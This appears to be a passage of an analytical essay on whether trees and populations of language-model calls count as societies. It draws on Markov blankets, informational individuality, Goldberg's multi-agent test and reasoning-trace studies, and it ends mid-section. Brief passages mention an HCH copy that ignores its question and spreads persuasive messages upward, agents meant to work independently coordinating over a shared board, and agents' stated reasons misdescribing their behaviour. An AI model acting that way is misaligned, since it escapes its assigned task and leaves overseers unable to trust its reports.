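The first term moves the density ρᵢ of living material in tube i towards its set point ρᵢ*, and the second evens out differences between connected tubes. The constants α and β set the strength of the two effects. This description contains no members with models of one another. A developmental biologist may describe regions of the mould as competent sub-agents that respond to local conditions and coordinate through chemical signals. Hallgren argues that neither description is simply wrong, since each gives good predictions in some contexts.

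But the two descriptions make different predictions. In the feedback equations, the mould has no memory beyond its present state, while the biologist expects it to adapt to new disturbances in ways that simple feedback doesn't explain. Experiments can show which description works better for a given disturbance. Accepting the biologist's sub-agents wouldn't make the mould a society on the thick account, because they needn't represent one another's goals.

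Frame-dependence therefore doesn't resolve the dispute. Two people could agree on every boundary, variable and goal in an ant colony and still disagree about whether it is a society, because one requires ants to model each other and the other doesn't. Changing the frame can change what they have to classify, but it doesn't determine which account of a society they should adopt.

It does shift much of the argument about particular cases to the question of what a component represents. The boiler with a stored set point shows that this question also leaves room for choice, but experiments limit that choice. For example, anyone who says that the man carrying the table represents only her pushes and pulls has to explain why news from a neighbour changes his route.

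The thin account depends on the observer too, because someone has to decide where each component ends. If a manufacturer seals the thermostat, boiler and pump in one box, a plumber who replaces only whole boxes may see a single component and no society, while the engineer who designed it still sees three components. An objective way to draw boundaries would help both accounts. Abel and colleagues mention one candidate, the Markov blanket, which is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside.

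## Can an informational boundary pick out the members?

If we could use statistics to divide a system into components, the plumber and the engineer would not have to argue about what counts as one part. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 for the more modest purpose of helping people reason about uncertain events.

Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, adapt one of Pearl's examples. A house alarm goes off when it detects movement, and sometimes when the electricity surges. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, have promised to phone the owner if they hear it, but John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when the alarm is silent. To predict whether John will phone, it's enough to know whether the alarm went off and how bad his tinnitus is, so these two variables are the Markov blanket of his call. Once you know both, learning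 that there was a burglar, or that Gloria has phoned, won't improve the prediction.

In general, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and any other direct causes of those effects. It satisfies

p(m, e | b) = p(m | b) × p(e | b)

Here m is the state of the inside, e is the state of the outside, and b is the state of the blanket. p means "the probability of", and the bar means "given". The equation holds when someone who already knows b learns nothing more about the outside by looking inside, or about the inside by looking outside.

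### Blankets within blankets

Karl Friston, the neuroscientist whom the forum commenter credited with the self-applied intentional stance, extended the idea to living things. In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) argued that if things affect one another only at short range, distant things must be independent given what lies between them, so blankets form without anybody drawing them. He added that whatever lies inside a blanket will appear to model its surroundings and act on them to preserve itself.

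Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, divide a blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. They argue that blankets nest, so that cells have blankets, and so do the organs made of those cells and the animals made of those organs. A blanket can also extend beyond the body. The water boatman, an insect, breathes underwater from air bubbles trapped in its hairs, and these bubbles are part of its blanket.

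According to *The inner screen model of consciousness* (2023), when two systems join, the blanket of the pair consists of the faces that each still exposes to their shared environment, and the faces between them become an internal boundary. In the language-model case, the user's question and the final reply form the outer blanket, and the questions and answers passed between calls lie inside it. For Kirchhoff and colleagues, a collection of blanketed parts has its own blanket only if the behaviour of the whole also constrains the parts.

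### One parent call and one child call

The smallest part of the language-model case shows what a blanket can establish. Suppose a parent call has a private context c, which covers what the user told it and any notes it has made. It sends a child call the prompt x, "How much would ten kilometres of tramway cost?" The child sees only x, does some hidden working h and returns a reply y. The probability of all four together is

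p(c, x, h, y) = p(c) × p(x | c) × p(h | x) × p(y | x, h)

The context c appears only in the first two factors, and the hidden working h only in the last two. Once x and y are fixed, the probabilities of c and h therefore separate:

p(h, c | x, y) = p(h | x, y) × p(c | x, y)

This is the blanket equation, with the child's working inside, the parent's context outside, and the prompt and reply as the blanket. Suppose the child can estimate the cost either from similar tram lines or by adding up materials and labour. An observer who reads the prompt and reply may be able to guess which method it used. Learning that the user is campaigning for the tram wouldn't change that guess. It could have changed the guess if the observer hadn't seen the prompt, because a campaigner's parent call might be more likely to ask about benefits than costs.

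The derivation doesn't require the child to be a language model. It also works for any pure function, meaning code whose output depends only on its input and which changes nothing else. Suppose a program sends a price of 50 to a function that adds 20% tax. The function calculates a tax of 10 and returns 60. The price determines the tax, so once the price is known, the tax is independent of everything the program keeps private. The function has a blanket but no goals and no model of the program that uses it, so a blanket marks an interface whether or not there is an agent behind it.

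Kirchhoff and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which two pendulums hang from a movable beam. The beam is the pendulums' blanket, since their movements are independent given its motion. The beam also synchronises the pendulums, so an observer can infer the state of one from the other. Kirchhoff and colleagues call this "mere active inference" and don't think it makes the pendulums autonomous. For autonomy, they require "adaptive active inference", in which a system chooses between actions by predicting their consequences.

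They imagine pendulums that could jump from beam to beam in search of others to swing with. Such a pendulum would need a model that included other pendulums. This is closer to the thick account, though predicting a swing is not the same as representing a goal. But both ordinary and jumping pendulums have blankets, so the difference between them must come from something other than a blanket.

### Shared weights and exact copies

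The derivation also assumes that the observer knows the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Parent and child usually run on the same weights. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the model always estimates costs from similar projects or always adds up materials and labour. The child replies with only a figure, which fits either method. The observer then reads the parent's private notes and finds an estimate based on similar projects. For the observer, the probability that the child used that method rises from 50% to 100%, although the prompt and reply haven't changed.

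The alarm works the same way. If the owner doesn't know whether it went off, a call from Gloria makes a call from John more likely, because both respond to the same alarm. Once the owner knows whether it went off, Gloria's call no longer changes the probability of John's. Similarly, parent and child become independent again for an observer who knows the weights. An engineer can therefore find a blanket where an outsider finds none, even though both look at the same parent and child.

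One could add the weights to the blanket, but then the boundary between the calls would include something that never passes between them. Common causes can also make people act alike. Two table carriers trained by the same firm may grip a table in the same way, but that doesn't make them one person.

*Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) points out that two exact copies of an object have the same content, so no informational property of their contents can tell them apart. The paper is about patterns in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules, but the point also applies to language models. If two child calls receive the same prompt and the software removes all randomness, their hidden working can match word for word. The paper's remedy is to intervene on one copy. Here, an engineer could change one child's prompt and check whether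 the other's working changes too.

### Predicting a system from its own past

Instead of looking for independence at a boundary, an observer could look for things that carry information forward in time. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, wanted a procedure that visitors to another planet could use to find individuals while knowing very little about the life there. They measure a system's autonomy as

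A = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ)

Sₙ is the system's state at step n, Sₙ₊₁ is its next state, and Eₙ is the state of its environment at step n. I is mutual information, so A is how much information the system's present state gives about its next state when the environment's state is already known. A variant, A* = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ), leaves out the environment. Non-closure, nC = I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ), is how much information the environment's state gives about the system's next state when the system's present state is already known. A system is informationally closed when nC is zero.

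Four lamps show how these differ. Each is equally likely to start on or off. For the first three, the environment is a button that somebody presses or not at each step, depending on a fair coin toss. For the fourth, the environment is another lamp. The values are in bits, where one bit is enough to answer a question with two equally likely answers.

| Lamp | A | A* | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays as it is, whatever happens to the button | 1 | 1 | 0 |
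| Is on at the next step only if somebody presses the button now | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Switches between on and off at each press | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stays as it is and always matches the other lamp | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The lamp that switches at each press scores differently on A and A* because its present state and the button predict its next state together, but neither does alone. The matching lamp scores zero on A because its own past adds no information about its next state once the other lamp's state is known. Krakauer and colleagues expect individual organisms to score high on A, and colonies to score high on the difference A* − A.

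To find a boundary, Krakauer and colleagues start with a few variables and keep adding more. Neither A nor A* can ever fall as the system grows, so a rise alone proves little. For example, two unconnected lamps that stay as they are have an A of 1 bit each and 2 bits together. Krakauer and colleagues therefore also look for a fall in nC, which doesn't happen with the two lamps. Adding a button to the lamp it switches raises A* from 0 to 1 and reduces nC from 1 to 0, so this test puts lamp and button together.

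This approach excludes the tax function, which scores zero because it keeps nothing from one use to the next. But a lamp that never changes gets the highest score. Krakauer and colleagues say that an individual also needs some way of correcting errors, as bodies do when they keep their internal conditions stable. This comes close to requiring a goal, since a system with a goal works towards it again after a disturbance. The central heating would meet this requirement even though none of its parts models another.

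The choice of time step matters too. A language model writes its reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on those before it. A call's past can therefore help predict it while it is writing, even if no private state persists into the next call. Krakauer and colleagues accept that a badly chosen time scale will hide the patterns they are looking for, but they hope the search for individuals will reveal which scales and variables to use.

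### Contour lines and rivers

Bruineberg and colleagues mainly object that the larger claims for blankets confuse a model with the thing it describes. A map shows rivers, which exist in the landscape, and contour lines, which don't. Blankets in Pearl's work are like contour lines, because they only indicate which variables matter for an inference, whereas Friston's work treats them as real boundaries, like rivers. Bruineberg and colleagues call these "Pearl blankets" and "Friston blankets" and argue that the success of the first doesn't justify belief in the second.

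They illustrate the problem with the simulated "primordial soup" in Friston's paper. Friston analyses the moving, interacting particles and finds what looks like a cell inside a membrane. But he chose the eight most densely connected particles as the inside and worked out the blanket from them. He counted only electrochemical links, although the particles also exert ordinary mechanical forces on one another. A different threshold for counting a link would have changed the connections he used to work out the blanket.

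Another of their examples is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain can both activate the same neurons in the spine. A blanket includes the other causes of a variable's effects, so the hammer belongs to the blanket of the patient's command, but nobody would call it part of the patient's boundary. The same problem arises when two people carry a table. Both of their pushes move it, so one person's push belongs to the blanket of the other's.

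In a more detailed model of the reflex, the hammer is no longer part of the blanket, because it strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine. A modeller can always insert a still closer cause, so where the blanket lies depends on how finely they divide the causes. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to find real boundaries must first justify their choice of model, and that the blanket may then add little. Anyone who believes in Friston blankets needs further assumptions about how the mathematics relates to the world, and any interesting conclusions may come entirely from those assumptions.

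Their paper drew many replies. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, find the distinction helpful but object to drawing it sharply, since there is a continuum between treating blankets as tools and treating them as real. Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, also discusses the distinction critically. He then assesses a second distinction from Bruineberg and colleagues in the light of instrumentalism, the view that scientific models are tools rather than literal descriptions. This second distinction is between inference with a model, where a scientist or an organism uses the model as a tool, and inference within a model, where the model is supposed to reveal a system's real boundary. By contrast, *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that Bruineberg and colleagues' criticism doesn't go far enough.

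*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) focuses on the difference between observing and intervening. It argues that a thinker must represent its own boundary and its relationship with the world to work out what its actions have caused, so the Markov blanket is "in the eye of the beholder". A boundary would then be something a component represents, much like a self-model, rather than something an outside statistician could use to find the components.

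Another defence of blankets makes them less useful for picking out members. In *One person's modus ponens*, Ramstead (2022) replies to a separate claim that some interesting systems have no blankets. He says that essentially all systems have them as the number of dimensions grows, if one allows "soft" blankets that don't seal completely. If so, finding a blanket around something hardly distinguishes it from anything else.

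A more technical objection applies directly to language-model calls. In a commentary published with Bruineberg and colleagues' paper, Virgo, Rosas and Biehl imagine that a friend gives you a phone number on a piece of paper. You memorise the number and put the paper away in a box. Your memory and the paper now share a number that appears nowhere in what you are sensing or doing, so the present state of your senses and movements isn't a blanket. They argue that the inside and the outside are independent only given the whole history of sensing and acting. Similarly, if a child call keeps private notes over several exchanges, the blanket between it and its parent has to include every message that has passed between them, not just the latest prompt and reply.

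Bruineberg and colleagues' criticism is convincing about organisms, where nobody has a complete list of causes. It has less force against a language-model tree, because engineers decide what each call receives. They can keep a child's prompt the same, change the parent's private context and confirm that the child's behaviour doesn't change. The boundary still depends on choosing calls as the units, rather than single words or whole programs. Once that choice is made, though, the boundary isn't just a feature of somebody's statistical model.

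### Functional closure

In *Minimum Viable Interiority*, Ionescu, Khan and colleagues propose a stronger condition. They ask how to build an individual out of many parts, and suggest that it needs an interior, meaning privileged access to internal states that drive its actions. Their design comes from "pandemonium", Oliver Selfridge's 1959 model of how people recognise patterns, in which simple units called daemons process the same input in parallel and a selector chooses among their results. Ionescu and colleagues stack such layers and require each one to be functionally closed, so that events within a layer explain what happens there. Neither outside observers nor the layers above have full access to what happens in a layer.

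In their scheme, an agent with λ layers contains 2^λ − 1 daemons, so an agent with two layers has three daemons and one with three layers has seven. They suggest that an interior appears once an agent has enough layers, but they don't know how many it needs. They propose an experiment comparing simulated agents with different numbers of layers, using a language model to power the daemons, but they report no results.

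Functional closure excludes the tax function, which has no layers and no internal states that drive actions of its own. It might also exclude the language-model tree. A child call's behaviour depends on a prompt from the layer above, so events in its own layer don't fully explain it. If Ionescu and colleagues allowed for such prompts, a parent that chose between the replies of two children would look much like their three-daemon agent. They would then have reason to call the whole tree an individual rather than an open collective such as a flock or swarm.

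The biological idea behind the proposal is more demanding. A living cell's metabolism produces the membrane that keeps the metabolism from dispersing, so the parts maintain the conditions for their own existence. Language-model calls don't do this, since ordinary software starts and stops them. But even this kind of self-maintenance doesn't make a system social, since two hermits on separate islands can keep themselves alive and have rich inner lives without forming a society.

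### From members to a society

An informational boundary can supply candidates for membership once an observer has chosen the variables and the time step. This is most useful to the thin account, because a blanket is close to a statistical definition of an interface. But even the thin account needs something to cross the boundary, since two unconnected lamps are independent without any blanket.

The thick account needs more than a list of members. The child call that estimates the cost of the tramway could work in two ways. It could infer what the parent will use the figure for and choose what to include accordingly, or it could just calculate the figure. In both cases, the prompt and reply separate the child's working from the parent's context, so the blanket equation holds equally well. The child has an other-model only in the first case, and nobody could tell which case it is from where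 the boundary lies.

The boundary does limit what such a model can contain. For an observer who knows the weights, the child's working can't carry more information about the parent's private context than the prompt does:

I(h; c) ≤ I(x; c)

If campaigners and opponents of the tram are equally likely to produce the same neutral question about its cost, the right-hand side is zero for that piece of context, and the child can't tell which side the user is on. If campaigners' questions tend to be about how cheaply the town could build the line, the child could make a reasonable guess. Under the thick account, that guess would count as an other-model only if the child used it to decide what to write.

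## Is an ordinary tree of language-model calls a society?

A child call can learn about its particular parent only from its prompt, so the verdict on language-model trees depends partly on how people build them. The idea came before the software. In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an imaginary arrangement called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person called Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can pass part of his question to this imitation of himself, which can pass part of that to another, and so on without end. HCH is the answering rule A that satisfies

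A(q) = Hugh(q, A)

for every question q, where Hugh(q, A) is the answer Hugh gives when he can consult A. Christiano offered it as a precise way to define what a person would conclude after ideal reflection. Nobody could build an endless tree of perfect imitations, but a language model can stand in for Hugh, and programmers can limit the number of levels.

### From prompt to answer

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, present a system of this kind for texts that are too long for a model to read at once. It works as follows:

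1. Software stores the user's whole prompt in a programming environment. The root model sees only a short description of it, such as its length and its first few words.
2. The root writes code that looks through the text and divides it into chunks.
3. The code sends each chunk to a new model call, together with a question.
4. The software stores the answers. It shows the root only a shortened version of anything the code prints.
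5. The root writes more code if it needs to, and the process ends when it stores a final answer.

By default the tree has a maximum depth of 1, so the children are ordinary calls that can't make calls of their own. Zhang and colleagues also tried other depths. The table shows scores out of 100 on a task whose answer depends on nearly every pair of entries in a long list.

| Maximum depth | GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini below it | Qwen3-Coder |
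|---|---|---|
| 0 (no child calls) | 43.9 | 17.3 |
| 1 | 58.0 | 23.1 |
| 2 | 65.5 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 76.0 | 21.1 |

Both root models scored only 0.1 when they had to read the list directly. Extra levels helped GPT-5 a lot on this task, but not Qwen3-Coder, which often made errors in its code and passed the problem down to its sub-calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the core experiments with two other models, also reports redundant sub-calls and long delays.

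Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a research tool in which the children do more of the work. A lead agent plans the research and starts three to five subagents in parallel. Each subagent searches the web, judges what it finds, searches again and returns its findings. The lead agent then decides whether to start more. While the subagents work, the lead agent can't redirect them and they can't coordinate with one another.

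Both systems are societies on the thin account, because text goes down through one interface and comes back up through another. Zhang and colleagues' system would qualify even at depth 0, because the root and the programming environment are already two components, one of which controls the other. The child calls therefore don't affect whether it counts as a society on this account, so the complaint that the thin account excludes too little applies here too.

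Anthropic compares its system with human societies, which became far more capable through collective intelligence. On an internal test, the lead agent with subagents did 90.2% better than a single agent. But Anthropic thinks such systems work mainly because they use enough tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes). In a separate test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. A group of people can also get more done by working more hours, and their social relations wouldn't explain that gain.

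### One text or several components?

The number of components in a tree is also open to question. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines a related design in which the model itself writes one marker to open a call and another to return an answer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the same process as a stack of "frames" in which the model can read only the top frame. A call adds a new frame to the top, and a return removes it and adds the answer to the frame below.

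An ordinary language model extends a text x by reading all of it, whereas a recursive one reads only the active frame:

Ordinary: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ ‖ f(xₜ)

Recursive: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ ‖ f(Π(xₜ))

Here f is the model, t counts the steps, ‖ joins two pieces of text and Π selects the active frame. The two formulas differ only in Π. The system can be seen as a single program using itself as a tool, since there is one model and one growing text, and only one frame is active at a time. Each call can also be counted as a component, since Π acts as an interface by preventing a child from reading its parent's frame. Both descriptions are accurate, so we can't tell from the formulas how many agents there are.

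### Goldberg's test

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg argues in *What makes multi-agent LLM systems multi-agent?* (2024) that most so-called multi-agent systems are single agents made of modules. Suppose a program teaches people about a topic by calling a "retrieval agent" to find documents, a "relevance agent" to filter them and a "summarisation agent" to write the lesson. Renaming these agents "tools" would not change what the program does. If the summarisation agent merges summaries from three sub-agents, it is averaging several attempts, which a single agent can also do.

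Goldberg rejects the other usual criteria for the same reason. A single agent can have several roles, prompts, sets of tools or underlying models, and it can make calls in parallel. What he does require is that at least some of the agents have a state that

- the other agents can't observe, and
- lasts from one call to the next and affects what the agent does.

His main example is a coder that writes a program and a verifier that checks it. The coder revises the program after each round of comments until the verifier accepts it. If the verifier starts afresh each time, it is just a function that the coder calls. But if it keeps its earlier comments, and perhaps the previous version of the program, the system is multi-agent. Suppose the verifier reports in the first round that the program crashes on an empty file. In the second round, it can check whether the coder fixed this if it has kept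 that comment, but it may miss the problem if it starts afresh.

Both conditions matter to Goldberg. Goldberg would regard the verifier as part of the coder if the coder could read the verifier's notes. The agents may otherwise be exact copies of each other. He gives the example of two negotiators that each choose a private range of acceptable prices and then exchange offers.

By this test, an ordinary tree is not multi-agent. A child's working disappears when it returns its answer, and the next child starts with none. The root keeps a history that its children can't see, but only until it answers the user.

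However, the test is less clear-cut than it looks, because a language model stores nothing between calls. Software usually gives it a memory by saving the conversation and sending it again. Goldberg admits that a function can imitate a lasting state in a similar way, by returning its notes with its answer and receiving them back at the next call, but he asks readers to treat this as a cheat. The verifier with a memory normally relies on some such method, so the more informative of his two conditions is privacy, which depends on who else can read the notes.

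Goldberg is defining multi-agent systems, not societies, though he complains that the label suggests social behaviour that most of them lack. If we used his test for societies, it would be stricter than the thin account, because it excludes function calls. But it wouldn't fall between the thin account and the thick one, because a system can meet the thick account's standard and still fail Goldberg's, which requires persistent memory. Two people who lose all memory of each other whenever they put a table down still model each other's goals while carrying it. Similarly, every Hugh in HCH who understands the arrangement knows what he and the other Hughs want, yet each question can go to a fresh copy that remembers nothing. Conversely, a verifier could keep a private list of past errors without representing anything the coder is trying to achieve. Persistent memory gives an agent more opportunity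 to build a model of another, but it is a separate requirement from having one.

### What a child call knows

To apply the thick account, we have to look at the prompts. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the root writes these prompts, but its own instructions include examples of how to write them.

| The child's task | What the prompt reveals about the parent's aim | What it reveals about other calls |
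|---|---|---|
| Find the "magic number" in a chunk of text | The question it wants answered | Nothing |
| Read one section of a book and gather information for a question | The question it wants answered | The section's number and the total |
| Read the last section and answer the question | The question it wants answered | What earlier calls found |
| Summarise the section under a given heading | Nothing | Nothing |

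A child's own goal is the easiest case. The prompt states the task and remains available while the child works. If the child writes that it still needs a figure for roadworks, then keeps working until it has one, it is using a representation of its own goal, much as the delivery robot used its record of where it was going. A child that immediately replies with a number shows no sign of a self-model, even if the number is right.

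Whether the child models its parent's goal depends more on the task. In the book example, the child has the question its parent is trying to answer, so it can select relevant information. In the summary example, it has only the request for a summary. It might infer the reason for the request, but it could also summarise well without representing any purpose beyond the summary itself.

The child usually has the least information about its siblings. The book example is odd because its prompts treat a series of calls as one agent with a memory. The prompt begins "You are iteratively looking through a book", and the one for the last section introduces the earlier calls' findings with "So far you know that". Taken literally, this would mean the child had made those findings itself. The wording is convenient and probably harmless.

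Anthropic's subagents receive fuller instructions, which include an objective, an answer format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task. Anthropic added these details after short instructions caused problems. When the lead agent asked several subagents to research the semiconductor shortage, one investigated the 2021 crisis in car manufacturing while two others both worked on supply chains in 2025. Clear limits prevent such duplication, but they don't require a subagent to know what the others are trying to find out. The limits serve the same purpose as assigning different jobs to the engineer's three components.

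The parent is in a better position to model its children, since it chose their tasks. Anthropic's lead agent can use a subagent's objective to judge whether the findings are good enough or whether to start another subagent, and its representation of that objective could count as an other-model. But Zhang and colleagues' root may write one prompt and send it in a loop with hundreds of different chunks. It can treat each call as a programmer treats a function, which has a purpose but no goals of its own.

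The thick account requires every member of a society to model the others. Siblings in a tree don't respond to one another's particular choices, so their models needn't be detailed, but each sibling must have some idea that other calls are pursuing related goals. A child that only summarises a section may lack even that, and one such child is enough to stop the whole tree from being a society. A parent and the children that do represent each other's goals could still form a smaller society within the tree.

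So an ordinary tree is usually not a society on the thick account, though the prompts don't show what a child does with the information it receives. A child asked only a neutral question about the tramway's cost might still have a general idea of why people ask about costs. An experimenter could test whether it uses such ideas by adding a sentence about the parent's purpose to the prompt and checking whether the answer includes different information.

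### Societies inside a single answer

Some researchers find a society within the text that a single model writes before it answers, without any tree of calls. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied this text, called a reasoning trace, on 8,262 problems. They compared two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with models trained only to follow instructions. Another language model looked for four conversational behaviours: asking and answering questions, changing perspective, conflict between perspectives, and reconciling them.

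The reasoning models showed far more of this behaviour, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for trace length. DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its instruction-following counterpart to ask and answer its own questions, 21 points more likely to change perspective and 19 points more likely to reconcile perspectives. In one chemistry trace, the judge identified five perspectives, including that of a sceptic who rechecked assumptions.

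Kim and colleagues also tested whether the conversational style affects performance. In a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, they found a pattern of internal activity that appears with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They strengthened or weakened this pattern while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. In one puzzle, the model had to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example by (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

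| Change to the surprise pattern | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Weakened | 23.8% |
| None | 27.1% |
| Strengthened | 54.8% |

Strengthening the pattern also increased all four conversational behaviours. But it made the model check its work and set subgoals more often too, so the improvement may not have come from conversation itself. Kim and colleagues found that strengthening randomly chosen conversational patterns did only about four points better than strengthening other random patterns.

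In another experiment, they trained a small model on such puzzles and rewarded it only for correct answers and formatting. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and it began writing questions and objections to itself. Training it first on dialogues made it learn faster. After 40 training steps, it solved about 38% of the puzzles, compared with 28% for a version first trained on monologues.

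These experiments are good evidence that a back-and-forth style helps such models reason, but much weaker evidence that a trace contains several members. Kim and colleagues checked the judge on transcripts of human debates, and its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the real numbers (0.86). But all of those debates had at least two speakers, so the check doesn't show whether the judge would mistake one person who keeps correcting himself for two people arguing.

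The results don't fit either account of a society neatly. Kim and colleagues define a society of thought as text that simulates a social exchange among several perspectives. They count questions, disagreements and agreements, but they don't test whether one perspective represents another's goals, so they assume something closer to the thin account. But the perspectives don't quite meet that standard, because no interface separates them. The model can read everything it has written so far, whichever perspective it is writing for. The perspectives would also fail Goldberg's test, since they have no private state.

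Kim and colleagues say they aren't taking sides on whether a trace is a discussion in a simulated group or one mind's simulation of a discussion. The second description requires fewer assumptions. A novelist can write an argument between two sisters and keep track of what each wants without making the manuscript a society. A model that does the same represents the goals of two characters, but neither character has a state of her own that represents anything.

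In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) go further than the study of reasoning traces, which two of them also worked on. They describe a society debating inside "every reasoning model", which is a broad claim to base on tests of a few models. They admit that today's traces resemble the transcript of a single town hall meeting and lack the hierarchy and division of labour of an effective group. They imagine an agent that creates an internal society to solve a problem. When one perspective in that society meets a harder problem, it creates a smaller society of its own, which dissolves when its work is done.

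This would combine the reasoning trace with the language-model tree. Evans and colleagues say less about what the members would have to know about one another. They argue that an agent's identity matters less than whether it can fill a role, as a court works whoever the judge is. The thin account fits this idea, because a role can work like an interface. But human judges and lawyers also know what the others are trying to do, and without that knowledge a court would work only for cases its rules had fully anticipated.

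### Agents that can address one another

Evans and colleagues also mention Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents interact, as an early glimpse of larger societies of agents, though they give no measurements of what happens there. Unlike siblings in a tree, agents on such a network can write to one another directly. A tree of N calls has N − 1 links, while a flat population in which every agent can address every other has N(N − 1)/2. With 100 members, the tree has 99 links and the flat population has 4,950.

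Software can offer both arrangements. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming tool, describes subagents that work independently and return results, and separate sessions that message each other. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work independently exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, according to a report that METR published in August and Grinbaum (2026) discusses in *The Hermon Moment*.

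Goldberg describes an arrangement even less like function calls, in which each agent works at its own pace. An agent can send a message and carry on without waiting for a reply, and an agent that is busy when a message arrives can answer, ignore or reject it. In an ordinary tree, parents wait for their children, and children cannot choose when to respond.

An agent can address others without modelling them. Grinbaum cites experiments in which populations of language-model agents settled on shared conventions that nobody had imposed. Suppose agents meet in pairs and succeed if both choose the same name for an object. If each agent repeats whichever name has recently worked best for it, one name can spread through the whole population without any agent representing what another wants, a result that resembles the ants' trails.

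Other research that Grinbaum cites found that an agent's judgement can change when most of the other agents disagree with it or when they seem more competent. Responding to apparent competence comes closer to an other-model, because the agent treats one source differently from another, but it still isn't a model of goals. A driver may trust one satnav more than another without thinking that either has goals.

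Persuasive messages can also spread in a tree, even though sibling calls can't exchange messages. Critics of HCH imagine a copy far down the tree that ignores its question and replies with something else that it says the person at the top urgently needs to know. If each parent finds the message convincing, it travels upwards. In an enormous tree, the messages that reach the top may be those that best persuade copies to pass them on, even if every copy is honest. Such messages are much like rumours in a human society, but the interfaces are enough to explain how they spread.

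One way to test whether agents model each other is to change one agent's goal. This is easier in a flat population, because that agent can tell any of the others about the change. In an ordinary tree, the test would work only between parent and child, because siblings cannot send each other messages. The agents' own explanations would be weaker evidence, since Grinbaum warns that the reasons agents write down may not accurately describe what caused their behaviour.

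## Could prompts bring a language-model tree up to the stricter standard?

Sibling calls in an ordinary tree can't write to one another, but whoever writes their prompts can tell each of them about the others. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, illustrate why this could be useful with an imagined retailer that has three agents. One predicts that an online craze will raise demand for old games consoles by 300%, and sends the forecast to the other two. The second agent orders a huge stock on the assumption that prices will stay the same, while the third raises prices by 250%. Customers lose interest just as the consoles arrive. Reid and colleagues call this kind of failure "deficient theory of mind", since neither agent allowed for what the other was trying to do.

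### What a node's prompt would contain

A node is one call, or one continuing agent, in a language-model tree. The thick account requires each node to model its own goal and the goals of the others, so a prompt written for the purpose has to supply both. It should also mention that the other nodes have the same information. The account doesn't strictly require this, but without it a node has no reason to expect the others to allow for its goal. In the tram example, the prompt for the child that works on costs might include the following:

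1. You are one of three children of the root. Your goal is to find out whether the town can afford the line.
2. The root wants to give the council sound advice. One of your siblings wants to know how many people would use the line, and the other wants to find a route that disrupts traffic as little as possible.
3. Every node has received this list of goals and knows that the others have it too.

The list includes goals as well as tasks because tasks alone would only stop the nodes from duplicating work. If the cost node is told that its sibling's goal is to limit traffic disruption, it can predict that the sibling will prefer the riverside to the main street, and it can price that route even though nobody has mentioned routes.

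If all the nodes read the last item, their goals can become common knowledge, as they would after a public announcement. Common knowledge of goals is the strongest of the four conditions that a stricter account might impose. But a node can't check that the others received the list. If a designer sent it to only one node, that node would be like Gershenson's robot, which expects a reaction from what turns out to be a box.

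The list wouldn't give the nodes persistent private state, but the thick account doesn't require that. The list also wouldn't make them partners, since the graduates in Searle's business school example have common knowledge of one another's goals and still act separately.

### How many models?

Suppose each of the root's three children has three children of its own. The tree then has 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 nodes and 12 links. If every node had to model every other node individually, there would be 13 × 12 = 156 models of other nodes. With one more level, the tree would have 40 nodes and 39 links, but 1,560 models of other nodes.

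The amount of text is manageable because every node can use the same list of goals. If each goal takes 30 words, the list for 13 nodes is 390 words long, and sending it to all of them takes about 5,000 words. For 40 nodes the total is 48,000 words, which is wasteful but possible.

Timing is a harder problem, because in an ordinary tree each child decides what to ask its own children only after it has started work. When the cost node begins, nobody knows what the nodes under its siblings will be trying to find out. An engineer could plan the whole tree in advance, but then the nodes could no longer decide how to divide a problem. The engineer could instead send out a new list whenever the tree grows, but this works only if the nodes keep running and can read it.

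Nodes could avoid most of this by using a general model of distant nodes. The cost node, for example, could assume that every node under the roadworks node is looking for ways to reduce disruption to traffic. It would then need individual models only of its parent, its two siblings and its three children. The root would need three individual models, each child six and each grandchild three, for a total of 3 + 18 + 27 = 48 instead of 156.

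### Ten agents and a hidden number

Christoph Riedl, whose study of human groups Kaufmann and colleagues cite, tested a much shorter instruction of this kind in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025). Groups of ten language-model agents played a guessing game. In each round, every agent chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeded if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate or see one another's guesses, and they weren't told the size of the group. After each round, the only feedback was whether the total was too high or too low.

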